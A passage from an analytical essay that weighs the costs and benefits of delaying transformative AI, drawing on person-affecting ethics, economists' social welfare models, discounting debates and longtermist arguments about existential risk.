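Bostrom has replied that the simple model is about life expectancy and that treating 97% as an acceptable risk would be highly misleading. The model leaves out diminishing returns and how benefits are distributed, so he goes on to other models. He also suggests that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if both lead to the same numbers of deaths and years of life. The machine could give everyone the same chance of surviving, but its results would be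 extremely unequal, which many people think is bad in itself.

The last point identifies a real difference between the two cases, since nobody gains a thousand years from a neighbour's death when everyone faces the same fate. But the reply about better models only partly meets the objection, because launching at a high risk can also be optimal under those models. With discounting, a doubled quality of life and γ at 0.26, an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year still leads to a launch at about 21%. If that risk is treated as a share of the population, the equivalent is a machine that kills 1.7 billion people. Calculations of life expectancy can't settle whether it matters that the developers would be taking a risk instead of killing deliberately, because that is a question about rights.

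### Children born during the delay

About 132 million children are born each year. On the strictest version of the view, a girl who will be born six months from now does not count in today's decision. If a launch tomorrow destroyed the world, her never being born would not add to the loss. If the launch happened a year from now instead, she would be alive and could lose as much as anyone else.

A broader version counts everyone who will exist no matter what people decide. This covers fewer children than it seems to, because a catastrophe before they were born would prevent them from existing, and even a small change in when their parents conceived would lead to different children. Another version counts everyone alive at launch. For a one-year delay, the choice of version makes little difference to the numbers, because a year's births equal 1.6% of the population.

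The change in who is alive matters more over longer periods. In the example with realistic ageing, people alive today do best if the launch comes in about seven years. By then, many older people will have died and hundreds of millions of children will have been born. The population will still be fairly young, and its death rate may still be about 0.75%. If officials redo the calculation every year for whoever is then alive, they will keep deciding to wait until the risk has dropped to about 6%, which takes more than 11 years. People alive today would be worse off than with a launch in seven years, even though the officials would be applying the same moral view each time.

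These postponements end in the example because the risk keeps falling, but Bostrom worries that in other cases they might not. If the people in charge are never very old or very ill, they may always prefer to wait a few more decades, and their successors may then have their own reasons to wait. He thinks competition between developers would probably prevent this, but a single dominant company or an international authority might delay indefinitely.

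### What existing people want

Critics of the paper point out that many people alive today want more than long and good lives for themselves. They also want their children to be happy, humanity to continue, and the world to remain one they understand. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, as desire theories hold, a person-affecting calculation should include these wishes. Human extinction would then also harm living people by destroying something they care about.

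Bostrom accepts part of this. A grandfather might want a later launch because his granddaughter has time to wait, but she might want an earlier one because he does not have that time. Bostrom expects such wishes to roughly cancel out. On the wish to live in an understandable world, he suggests that AI might help by explaining things better, and notes that most people already do not understand the devices and institutions they rely on. He leaves the wish for humanity to survive to a separate analysis.

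Haggstrom's complaint about ignored preferences applies to this view, which counts existing people but gives no weight to their concern for future generations. This is a serious gap because the wish for humanity to survive favours delay, and there is no obvious matching wish that favours speed.

A reader modified the basic model to ask how long people would wait if they were willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% initial risk and safety progress of 10% a year, the best choice without any sacrifice is to launch after eight months, which gives people about 1,120 expected years. Accepting 1,008 years instead allows a wait of 11 years, which lowers the risk at launch from nearly 19% to about 6%. In every case the reader tested, giving up 10% of life expectancy lengthened the wait to at least four years, and giving up half lengthened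 it to at least 28.

The reader called the method crude. It assumes that people will make the full sacrifice, even where safety work makes no progress and the sacrifice achieves nothing. It also relies on life expectancies far beyond anything people have experienced, so nobody knows what share of those years people would give up. Still, many parents make large sacrifices for their children, and giving up 10% of a lifespan does not seem extreme if a person still has a thousand years left.

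Haggstrom expects that most people would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. If so, diminishing returns from extra years probably cannot explain the refusal. For someone with 40 years left, a formula of Bostrom's type would support refusing only if 1,000 years were worth at most about 1% more than 40. Some people may see that little extra value in a very long life. Others may distrust the promise, or object to gambling with everyone else's life.

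A related complaint is that AI may not be the only way to save people. Several readers mentioned cryonics, the preservation of people at very low temperatures after death in the hope of reviving them later. If it worked, some deaths during a delay would not be permanent. Bostrom agrees that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would justify a longer wait. He thinks there is at least a reasonable chance that existing preservation methods are already good enough, but hardly anyone uses them. If one in ten of the people who died during the year could later be revived, the break-even reduction at a 20% risk would fall only from 0.53 to 0.47 points.

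### Whether the view should guide policy

Another objection applies the view to earlier generations. Suppose people in 1800 had been offered a 5% chance of 1,400-year lives and a 95% chance of extinction. The gamble was worth 70 expected years each, more than most of them had left, so on this view they should have accepted it. Doing so would probably have prevented the existence of everyone alive today. A critic concludes that the view cannot be a sound basis for public decisions. A defender can reply that people who never existed would have had no complaint. That reply is consistent, but people alive today who accept it must agree that the gamble would have been reasonable, and many will see this as a reason to give up the view.

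Bostrom told critics that this view might be one part of a more plausible moral outlook, though he would not argue that it is the correct stance. If so, working out its consequences separately is useful, as it is with other moral theories. He does not claim that governments should rely on the view alone, but he argues that they already act more like representatives of their living citizens than like guardians of all possible people. They spend far more on present services than on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste, and they often leave large debts to their successors.

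Bostrom's critics answer that giving future people less weight is very different from giving them none. Governments plan nuclear waste storage for hundreds of years. If everyone alive became infertile but could otherwise expect a happy life, almost any politician would call it a disaster. On Bostrom's version of the person-affecting view, it would be bad only to the extent that it made living people's lives shorter or worse. This example is strong evidence that ordinary policy does not follow a strict person-affecting view, even if most public spending appears to.

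Haggstrom also objects to the way Bostrom presents the argument. He calls the restriction to existing people a kind of "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown conclusions that readers will take as advice. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for publishing this half of the analysis first, when decisions about AI may be made before the other half appears. Bostrom concedes that people may well quote the paper without its qualifications. He writes in the paper that the models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

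These complaints do not show that the calculation is wrong for the people it covers. Someone who gives living people most of the weight, but not all of it, can still use the one-year rule to estimate how much a delay would harm them. At a 10% transition risk and the actual death rate, that harm is equivalent to about 0.6 percentage points of risk. If this person also values humanity's survival, a smaller reduction in risk is enough to justify the delay, because a catastrophe would destroy more of what they value while the number of people who die during the wait stays the same.

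## Social welfare calculations in economics

A calculation based on life expectancy leaves out most of the effect of income. If AI made people many times richer, a year's delay would also be a loss to those who live through it. Economists include this loss by using a social welfare function, a rule that turns the well-being of everyone in a society into a single number. The usual one adds up well-being across people and years:

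W = ∫ e^(−ρt) × N(t) × u(c(t)) dt

N(t) is the number of people alive in year t, and c(t) is what each of them consumes. Utility, u(c), is the well-being a person gets from a year at that level of consumption, and ρ is the discount rate. People born later count too, but discounting shrinks their share of the total, W. Economists use the term "social planner" for an imaginary decision-maker who tries to maximize W.

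### How quickly extra consumption loses value

A second car usually improves a person's life less than the first. The symbol θ stands for how quickly extra consumption loses value as a person consumes more. If θ is 1, utility is logarithmic, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. If θ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if θ is 3, it adds a quarter as much.

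The planner also needs to know how good it is to be alive at all. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero and uses the value of a statistical life to estimate the utility of being alive. A year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, who consumes about $40,000 a year, so a life-year is worth about six years of consumption.

With θ at 2, utility has an upper limit. If a year at today's average American consumption has a utility of 6, a year of unlimited consumption has a utility of only 7. With θ at 3, the limit is 6.5. Extinction loses all 6, while unlimited wealth adds at most 1, so a planner with these values will accept only a small risk of extinction to make people richer. Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, and a planner who uses it will accept a much larger risk.

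### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In Jones's first model, a powerful AI raises consumption by a rate g for each year of use and carries a yearly extinction risk δ. The planner can switch it off at any time and keep the gains. As people grow richer, their lives become more valuable relative to further consumption, so the best policy is to stop once a life-year is worth g/δ years of consumption.

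If growth is 10% and the yearly risk is 1%, the planner stops using the AI when the value of a life-year has risen from six years of consumption to ten. With logarithmic utility, this takes 40 years of growth and a 55-fold rise in consumption, and the risk over those 40 years produces the one-in-three chance of extinction. With θ at 2, consumption only has to rise 57%, so the planner stops after four and a half years. If the yearly risk is 2%, the planner never switches the AI on, because the stopping point is five years of consumption and a life-year is already worth more than that. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration, but they show how sensitive the logarithmic result is to the yearly risk.

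In his second model, extinction can occur only at the moment of adoption, and the planner must either adopt the AI permanently or never adopt it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest extinction risk the planner would accept.

| How quickly consumption loses value | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
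|---|---|---|---|
| Almost logarithmic (θ = 1.01) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| θ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| θ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Lower mortality raises every limit, as the last column shows. In Jones's model, dying of cancer and dying in an AI catastrophe are equal losses to the person who dies, so the planner will accept more of one risk to reduce the other.

Economists disagree about the right value of θ. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari uses evidence on how the value of a statistical life rises with income, which suggests a θ of 0.3 to 0.8. Values in that range would make the planner even more willing to take risks than in the first row. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, prefer 1.5, based on studies of how individuals save and take risks. All these studies involve people with ordinary incomes, so they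 are weak evidence about the value of a 55-fold rise.

Every figure in the table compares adopting AI with giving it up forever. Jones notes that it may be best to wait while safety work can still lower the risk, and to apply his limits only once it no longer can.

### A pause that buys safety

Houlden added a pause to Jones's first model. In Jones's version, the economy does not grow without AI, which overstates the benefit of AI. When Houlden let the economy grow by 2% a year without AI, the optimal period of AI use under near-logarithmic utility fell from 37 years to 15.

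Houlden then considered a six-month pause in a world where AI brings 30% growth and a yearly extinction risk of 1%. The pause lowered that yearly risk to either 0.95% or 0.9%, equivalent to safety progress of about 10% or 19% a year. Even the smaller rate is twice the middle value in the range given earlier. The pause raised welfare only when consumption lost value slowly and either the discount rate was low or the pause achieved the larger reduction. In the best case, it raised the discounted value of the future by 3.27%. The losses in other cases were around 0.4%.

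A pause does worse when θ is high, probably because a high θ makes the planner cautious, and a cautious planner uses the AI only briefly. By Jones's stopping rule, a planner with θ at 2 would use this AI for about five years and face a total risk of about 5%, so cutting the yearly risk by a tenth lowers the total risk by only half a percentage point. A planner with logarithmic utility would use it for 80 years and has far more risk to reduce.

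This result depends on being able to switch the AI off. If transformative AI is permanent once it arrives, a cautious planner cannot limit the danger by switching it off early, so a pause beforehand is more valuable. Houlden also tried to find the best length of pause, but later reported an error in the code. With the corrected code, some pause is best in certain cases, so the original table of pause lengths is unreliable.

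### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI is coming and calculates how much income people should give up to make it safer. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He grants that 4% may not have been the right amount.

His main case assumes a 1% risk of extinction that occurs once, after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He values a life at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

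Nobody knows the true values, so Jones ran 10 million simulations that varied the initial risk from 0% to 2%, the share of that risk that could be removed from none to all, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. He also varied how well spending worked and how soon the danger came. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. It was zero in a third of them, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. When he also counted as many future people as there are people alive now, the average rose to 18.4%.

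These figures support spending much more on safety, but they do not show that a delay is worthwhile. The model does not include the option of postponing AI, and Jones's August 2025 slides list slowing down only as an open question. The costs also differ, because safety spending uses up income people already have, while a delay postpones income AI would bring.

As Lashkari points out, most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops, so the two are hard to separate in practice. For instance, requiring companies to test each model for six months would cost money and take time. Jones's estimate also depends on how much risk each dollar removes, and he has no data on this.

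### How much extinction risk a planner would accept

Growiec and Prettner reach a much more cautious result than Jones. Their planner chooses between a world without transformative AI, where consumption grows by 1.75% a year, and one with it, where consumption grows by 30% a year unless AI kills everyone at the start. In their main case, with θ at 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, the planner accepts the AI only if the extinction risk is below 0.28%. The limit is about 45% with logarithmic utility and about 0.001% with θ at 2.

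Another scenario involves an AI that will certainly cause extinction, but only later. In the main case, the planner accepts this AI if extinction is at least 196 years away. This is consistent with the 0.28% limit on extinction risk because, at a 3% discount rate, everything after year 196 makes up only about 0.28% of the value of a future with steady well-being.

The very low limits come largely from how Growiec and Prettner value life. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life would have no value. With θ at 1.5, a life-year is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's work. Using Jones's figure and keeping everything else the same raises the limit from 0.28% to about 16%. Hardly anyone behaves as if a year of life were worth 430 years of income, so 0.28% is probably far too low for a planner who respects how people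 trade money against safety.

### The break-even point for a one-year delay

The same inputs can be used to calculate a break-even point for a one-year delay, which is different from these limits. Suppose AI would raise growth from 2% to 10% a year. If it arrives a year late, the economy grows by 2% in that year instead of 10%. From then on, people's consumption is always about 8% lower than it would have been at the same date, and its logarithm is lower by about 0.08.

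With logarithmic utility, that loss is equivalent to 0.08 years of today's consumption for every year of life. Jones's slides value 30 remaining years of life at about 120 years of consumption, so a life-year is worth about four. The break-even risk reduction is

(0.10 − 0.02) / 4 = 0.02, or two percentage points

Over 30 years, a person loses the equivalent of 2.4 years of consumption because of the delay. Dying would lose them 120, so the delay breaks even if it lowers the transition risk by 2 percentage points. If that risk is 10%, the year would have to remove a fifth of it, which matches the high value for safety progress. With Jones's earlier figure of six years of consumption per life-year, rather than four, the break-even reduction is about 1.3 points.

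The two-point figure is too high if people keep getting richer, because a catastrophe would then destroy better lives than today's. Once consumption has risen tenfold, a life-year is worth 6.3 years of consumption under logarithmic utility, and the loss from the delay is equivalent to 1.3 points. With θ at 2, a life-year is worth 49 years of consumption, and the loss is equivalent to 0.16 points. Averaged over all future years at a 3% discount rate, the break-even is about 1.1 points with logarithmic utility, 0.4 with θ at 2, and 0.2 with θ at 3. Allowing for a 10% chance that the transition fails anyway lowers the logarithmic figure to about 0.8.

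Converting Growiec and Prettner's figures in the same way gives a break-even of about 0.01 points in their main case. It would be about 0.6 points if a life-year were worth six years of consumption.

If θ is below 1, as Lashkari's evidence suggests, the break-even is slightly higher. At 0.7, it stays below 2.4 points no matter how rich people become. In many of Growiec and Prettner's cases with θ at 0.7, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction rather than give up AI forever, but should still wait a year if that removes two and a half points of risk.

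The calculation uses American values, and poorer people might reasonably choose differently. Under logarithmic utility, a life-year is worth only 1.7 years of consumption to someone who consumes a tenth as much as an average American, and their break-even is nearly five points. Jones argues more generally that poor people would be more willing to gamble for higher living standards. But they would benefit only if the growth reached them. If the value of life instead rises in line with income, as it roughly does outside the United States, the break-even is the same for rich and poor.

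A jump to 10% growth may also be unrealistic. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, reports simulations in which growth eventually becomes explosive but speeds up only slowly, because the tasks that AI cannot yet do hold back the rest. The loss from a delay in a later year depends on how much AI has raised growth by then. If it has raised growth only from 2% to 3%, the loss is 0.01 instead of 0.08, and the break-even falls to a quarter of a point. Jones adds that the dangers may come sooner than the gains. An AI that is superhuman only at programming could help someone attack the financial system long before AI has transformed the economy.

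Deaths during the delay raise the break-even threshold further. If AI would halve a death rate of 1% a year, an extra 0.5% of the population dies during a one-year delay. In Jones's second model, the population then stays 0.5% smaller than it would have been, which raises the threshold by half a percentage point whatever the value of θ. With θ at 2 and a 3% discount rate, the deaths raise the threshold slightly more than all the lost income does.

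### Whether to discount future people's welfare

The discount rate in these calculations applies to well-being, not money, because θ already accounts for people being richer later. The part of the rate that allows for catastrophes is not very controversial. The disputed part is impatience, which counts a person's happiness or pain for less simply because it comes later.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, calculate the discount rate that the risk of death alone would justify. A selfish person who faces a 1% yearly risk of dying and a 0.1% yearly risk of human extinction would discount at about 1.1%. For a population of constant size, births offset ordinary deaths, so only the 0.1% remains. The paradox in their title is that people who come to believe extinction is more likely will discount the future more, and so have less reason to invest in preventing it. Discounting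 more is reasonable for dangers that nobody can reduce, but a planner should not discount the future because of a danger that the plan itself could remove.

The main argument against discounting further is that a person's date of birth has no moral importance. At a discount rate of 3% a year, one person's pain today counts as much as the same pain in 19 people a century from now, or about 370 people in two centuries. Someone who buried dangerous waste could hardly excuse the harm by saying that its victims would be born later. On this view, people's impatience in their own lives gives them no right to discount the lives of others.

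Defenders of discounting reply that a planner should respect the preferences of the people who make the sacrifices. They also argue that people may care more about their own children than about strangers in the distant future, just as they care more about their families than about strangers now. But observed preferences do not support a single rate. Growiec and Prettner cite an average of 33% a year from experiments with individuals, while economic models typically use about 5%. Houlden suggests using two rates, so that people can be impatient about their own later years while the planner gives each generation equal or nearly equal weight.

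A more technical argument for discounting is that, without it, the sums may not give usable answers. In some of Growiec and Prettner's cases with a rate of 0.2%, welfare is infinite both with and without AI, so the planner cannot compare the two. Low rates can also imply huge sacrifices. With logarithmic utility, 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, their planner would give up 87% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% extinction risk. At a 1% rate, the planner would give up 98%. But 87% is already extreme, so discounting does little to solve this problem. The difficulty of adding up welfare over an infinite future is a reason to look for better mathematics, but it doesn't show that later people matter less.

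The next table shows how the choice affects the break-even point. It assumes that a life-year is worth four years of consumption today and that AI raises growth from 2% to 10%. It leaves out deaths during the wait, background risk and side effects. In the third column, growth returns to 2% after 40 years, and the delayed economy then catches up.

| Discount rate on well-being | Logarithmic utility | Logarithmic, fast growth ends after 40 years | θ = 2 | θ = 3 |
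|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3 points | 1.2 points | 0.6 points | 0.4 points |
| 3% | 1.1 points | 0.9 points | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |
| 1% | 0.6 points | 0.3 points | 0.15 points | 0.09 points |
| 0.1% | 0.08 points | 0.01 points | 0.02 points | 0.01 points |

A lower discount rate makes waiting easier to justify in every column, because a catastrophe destroys the whole future while a delay leaves each later generation only slightly worse off. If the period of fast growth ends, generations far enough in the future lose nothing from the delay.

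This seems to conflict with some published results. In Growiec and Prettner's logarithmic case, lowering the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% raises the acceptable extinction risk from 45% to 88%. Jones finds that a planner who discounts very little would accept a risk of about 90% if AI brought unlimited consumption and also halved the death rate. Both results compare AI now with no AI ever, and a patient planner loses an enormous amount by giving up AI forever. A one-year delay preserves nearly all of that value. In Growiec and Prettner's example, the same fall in the discount rate lowers the break-even for a one-year delay from 1.4 points to about 0.2.

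The extra half a percentage point for deaths does not shrink with the discount rate as long as each life saved makes the population permanently larger. Jones assumes this by holding the birth rate constant. If the number of births each year is fixed instead, the population eventually returns to the size it would have had, because the people who die during the delay would have died later anyway. The loss then lasts only as long as their lives would have, and a planner who hardly discounts the future will give it very little weight compared with the loss of all later generations.

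## Counting everyone who could ever live

On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the most well-being summed over everyone who will ever live. A child born a million years from now counts as much as a child alive today, and bringing a happy person into existence makes the world better. The social planner in economic models comes close to this view when the discount rate is near zero.

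Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* opens with the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the second would be many times worse, because survivors of the first could rebuild and their descendants might flourish for billions of years. A calculation of delay under the total view therefore uses an enormous V, the value that a catastrophe would destroy.

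### Bostrom's argument from lost lives

*Astronomical Waste* begins with an estimate of how many people advanced technology could support. Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. If an average star could support 10 billion people, 10²³ people could be alive at once. If that population were replaced every century, each second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than 10¹³ possible lives. If computers powered by the stars could simulate human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives per second.

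The next premise is that these lives would be worth living and that each one adds to the value of the future. People who hold suffering-focused views dispute this, but a person does not have to be a utilitarian to accept it. Bostrom notes that the argument also works if what matters is friendship, noble character or the appreciation of beauty, provided that one person's good does not count for less because many others have it too. The argument can also hold if later goods are discounted to some extent.

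Bostrom concludes that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, even though settling space one second earlier would create more than ten trillion lives. His last premise is that galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people can realistically cause lasts for years or decades. Such a delay would therefore lose only a small fraction of the future that an existential catastrophe would destroy entirely.

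That figure follows from assuming that a settled future would last a billion years and that each year would be equally good. Lowering the risk by one percentage point is then worth 1% of a billion years, or 10 million years. A one-year delay loses a billionth of the total, so it breaks even if it lowers the risk by about one in a billion, or 0.0000001 percentage points. In Bostrom's most cautious case, a one-year delay loses 10²¹ lives out of 10³⁰, which is also one in a billion.

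The number of people per star has no effect on this threshold. If simulated minds are impossible, the delay and a catastrophe both lose fewer lives, by the same proportion. The argument also holds without space travel. If a population of today's size survived on Earth for another 10,000 years, people would live about 80,000 billion more life-years, the estimate that the imaginary Ben used earlier. A lost year would then be worth 0.01 percentage points of risk. The middle estimate of the life-years lost because medical advances arrive later, about 0.9 billion, would add only 0.001 points.

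### What the universe loses in a year

Cosmologists can estimate the lost resources more directly. The universe is expanding, and most distant galaxies are moving away too fast for a spacecraft leaving today to ever reach them. About 20 billion galaxies are still reachable at the speed of light. Roughly three of them become unreachable each year, so a year's delay loses about one part in 5 billion of the resources that humanity could ever use. If that were the only loss, the break-even would be 0.00000002 percentage points.

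| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 year | about 0.00000002% |
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |

Slower spacecraft would reach far fewer galaxies, but at any speed above roughly 2% of the speed of light, a year's delay would lose about the same share of them. If a civilisation could only use starlight as the stars gave it off, the loss would still be about one part in 4 billion a year. Delay would lose thousands of stars every second, but a one-year delay would make up for this if it improved humanity's chance of ever setting out by one part in 5 billion.

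Whether a delay shortens the future depends on what eventually ends humanity. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* treats the value of the future as the area under a curve that shows how well things are going at each moment. A delay moves the later part of the curve a year to the right. If humanity will end on a fixed date, for example when the sun burns out, the delay adds a year at today's standard of living but cuts off the final year, which could be far better.

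But the date of humanity's end may depend on progress itself. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) considers a world in which people will eventually invent something that destroys them. If all progress in that world came a year later, the destruction would too, and humanity would get an extra year without losing anything. The essay compares faster progress in such a world to skipping an early track on an album that keeps improving, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer good song.

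The essay takes no position on which kind of ending is more likely. It considers a shift in all kinds of progress at once, whereas a pause in AI would delay one technology while politics and safety research continued. Forethought suggests speeding up moral and institutional progress, and perhaps delaying technology, if faster progress in general turns out to be harmful.

### Adding background risk

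Bostrom's comparison leaves out what could happen during the wait. A simple model adds it by assuming that successful AI would protect humanity from all later existential catastrophes, and that a failed transition would end everything. Only one thing then matters, which is the chance of reaching the safe future. If background risk is h a year and the transition risk at time t is p(t), that chance is

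Q(t) = e^(−ht) × (1 − p(t))

The first factor is the chance that humanity survives until the launch, and 1 − p(t) is the chance that the launch succeeds. Waiting increases Q as long as the chance of success grows proportionally faster than h, which means that

yearly fall in risk > h × (1 − p)

Suppose the transition risk is 20% and background risk is 0.1% a year. An immediate launch has an 80% chance of success. If humanity waits a year, it has a 99.9% chance of surviving to launch, so the launch itself must then have about an 80.08% chance of success to keep the overall chance at 80%. Waiting therefore breaks even if it cuts the transition risk by 0.08 percentage points, which is a rate of safety progress of 0.4% a year. The middle value given earlier, 5% a year, would cut the risk by one percentage point, about 12 times what is needed.

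The short equation at the start would put the figure at 0.1 points, because it ignores the chance that the transition fails anyway.

| Background risk per year | Break-even at 5% transition risk | At 20% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.001 points | 0.0008 points | 0.0005 points |
| 0.01% | 0.01 points | 0.008 points | 0.005 points |
| 0.1% | 0.1 points | 0.08 points | 0.05 points |
| 1% | 1.0 points | 0.8 points | 0.5 points |

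The top row uses only Ord's estimate for nuclear war, and the bottom row assumes a very pessimistic view of the present world. Lost time would add less than 0.0000001 points to any of these figures. With background risk at 0.1% a year, the expected loss from a catastrophe during the delay is about a million times the loss from the delay itself, because a catastrophe would take away the whole future rather than one year of it. People who hold the total view but disagree about the threshold therefore disagree mostly about the risks from pandemics, nuclear war and existing AI.

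The same model gives the best total wait. If transition risk falls by a fraction g each year, people should launch once it has dropped to

p* = h / (h − ln(1 − g))

With safety progress of 10% a year and background risk of 0.1%, p* is about 0.9%. Starting from 20%, the risk takes 29 years to fall to that level. Under the same assumptions about safety, Bostrom's basic model for existing people recommended a delay of eight months, or about seven years with realistic death rates.

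A permanent ban does badly in this model unless background risk eventually disappears. If that risk stayed at 0.1% a year, humanity would last another 1,000 years on average. A launch with a 99% chance of failure would still be worth far more, because it would offer a 1% chance of a billion years. Like Bostrom's 97% limit, this comparison applies only to a permanent ban, but it means supporters of the total view want any delay to end eventually.

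The model also predicts a conflict between humanity's interests and those of particular governments. A government that fears a nuclear attack might put the yearly risk to its own survival at 1%. By the same formula, it would launch transformative AI once transition risk fell below about 9%. Suppose researchers publish a technique that cuts the risk from 12% to 8%. This could put humanity in greater danger, because the government would launch immediately instead of waiting for the risk to fall further.

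### If the danger never ends

The model assumes that successful AI makes humanity safe for good. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad asks how much survival is worth if it does not. His simplest model gives each century of human life a value v and gives every century the same risk of extinction, q. The expected value of the future is then

v × (1 − q) / q

If q is 20%, the whole future is worth only four centuries of human life. If q is 0.1%, it is worth 999 centuries.

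As a result, halving existential risk in the present century is worth half of v, the value of one century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Even removing this century's risk completely is worth no more than v. If the risk stays high afterward, humanity will probably be wiped out a few centuries later anyway, which weakens the common claim that high existential risk makes safety work overwhelmingly important.

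Thorstad then makes the assumptions more favourable to safety work. Suppose each century is better than the last, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as ours. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is then worth half of v. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5v. Both amounts are still modest, but if the risk were 0.2% per century, they would rise to 50v and about 50,000v. The argument that safety work is astronomically important is therefore strong only for those who think the risk is low.

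The best reply is that humanity is passing through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", after which it will be much safer. Thorstad finds that this can restore the astronomical value of safety, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is extremely low. With a 20% risk per century for two centuries and 0.01% afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the value drops to three centuries. He compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day, who should do a great deal to survive if the danger lasts a weekend, but would do better to enjoy the time left if it lasts a year, because death is then almost certain.

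Thorstad doubts most of the reasons people give for expecting the danger to pass. One is that countries would care more about shared risks if they united. He replies that several countries already have at least 5% of the world's population, so unity could make the problem at most 20 times as important to them. Another is that richer societies will spend more on safety because they have more to lose. He answers that new technology causes most of the danger, and that safety technology can itself be dangerous. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also send one towards it.

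However, Thorstad leaves aside the argument that matters most here, that advanced AI could itself end the dangerous period, saying that it raises too many further questions for one paper. His objections therefore do not address the view that the time of perils will be short because successful AI will prevent wars and pandemics. Someone who expects AI to produce new weapons faster than new defences would not have this reason to think the period will be short.

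His argument weakens the case for spending on safety much more than the case for a delay. A shorter future lowers both the value of surviving the transition and the value of arriving there early, and the threshold for delay depends on the ratio between them. Suppose the world faces a 20% risk of extinction per century, before and after the transition, on top of a 20% risk from the transition itself. A year of waiting then carries a background risk of about 0.22%, and the delay breaks even if it cuts the transition risk by about 0.18 percentage points.

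People alive today matter more in this case. With a 20% risk of extinction per century, humanity survives for about 450 years on average. At a population of 8 billion, that future contains 3,600 billion life-years, and losing 0.9 billion of them because medical advances arrive later adds about 0.03 percentage points to the threshold. A supporter of the total view who accepts Thorstad's pessimistic model should therefore support a one-year delay if it reduces risk by at least roughly 0.2 points, which is well below the middle estimate of what a year's delay achieves at that level of risk.

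### Futures that are neither near-best nor worthless

Bostrom's rule of reducing existential risk above all else treats the future as if it will be either excellent or nearly worthless. MacAskill and Assadi reject this in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). They divide the effect of any action into two parts:

(change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe) × (value of a surviving future without the action) + (chance of avoiding catastrophe with the action) × (change in the value of a surviving future)

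The main defence of Bostrom's rule, as they see it, is that the second part is always negligible. 

One possible reason is that any decent civilisation would eventually work out what is best and do it. MacAskill and Assadi answer that a permanent dictator might learn what is best and not care. Another is that there may be a limit to how good the future can be. A hundred billion people living wonderful lives might already be close to that limit, and hardly anyone would trade that outcome for a 99.9% chance of extinction and a 0.1% chance of something better. But a limit on how bad the future can be is much less plausible, so futures that contain great suffering could still differ widely in value. Different groups might also divide up space, with some using their shares well and others badly, which would leave the value of the future as a whole somewhere in between.

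Small differences in how well surviving futures go can decide whether a delay is worthwhile. Suppose the transition risk is 20% and a year of waiting would make surviving futures 1% better on average, perhaps because governments had time to agree on better rules for AI. That improvement would be worth as much as cutting the risk by 0.8 percentage points, ten times the break-even reduction of 0.08 points. If the delay instead made surviving futures 1% worse, it would have to cut the risk by about 0.9 points to break even. A 0.1% loss would double the break-even reduction to about 0.16 points.

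*Beyond Existential Risk* lists international limits on computing power among the ways to give humanity more time to deliberate. But it also describes a case in which a strong world government would lower the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, while its authoritarian control would make the future permanently 5% less valuable. Bostrom's rule favours this government, even though the loss is about five times as large as the gain. An international body powerful enough to enforce a pause in AI might have a similar effect.

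It is hard to say whether a one-year delay would make the long-term future better or worse. MacAskill and Assadi think that AI could make institutions or values permanent this century, and that this is at least as likely as extinction. An AI system could keep exact copies of itself and enforce the same constitution indefinitely. The circumstances of the transition therefore matter, but whether they would be better a year later depends on who is in power and what people do with the extra time.

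### Predicting and influencing the far future

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) argues that the value of society's most important choices depends mainly on their effects more than about a century away. One objection is that nobody can predict effects that far ahead. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2019) tries to make this objection precise by comparing actions aimed at the near future with actions aimed at the far future, whose effects are harder to predict the further away they are.

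A simple calculation shows how much such doubts could matter. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance of an event after which history will turn out the same whatever people do now. This works like a 1% discount rate, since later benefits are less and less likely to depend on today's choice. With a 20% transition risk and a 0.1% background risk, the break-even rises from 0.08 to about 0.9 percentage points. If the yearly chance is 0.1% instead, it rises only to about 0.16.

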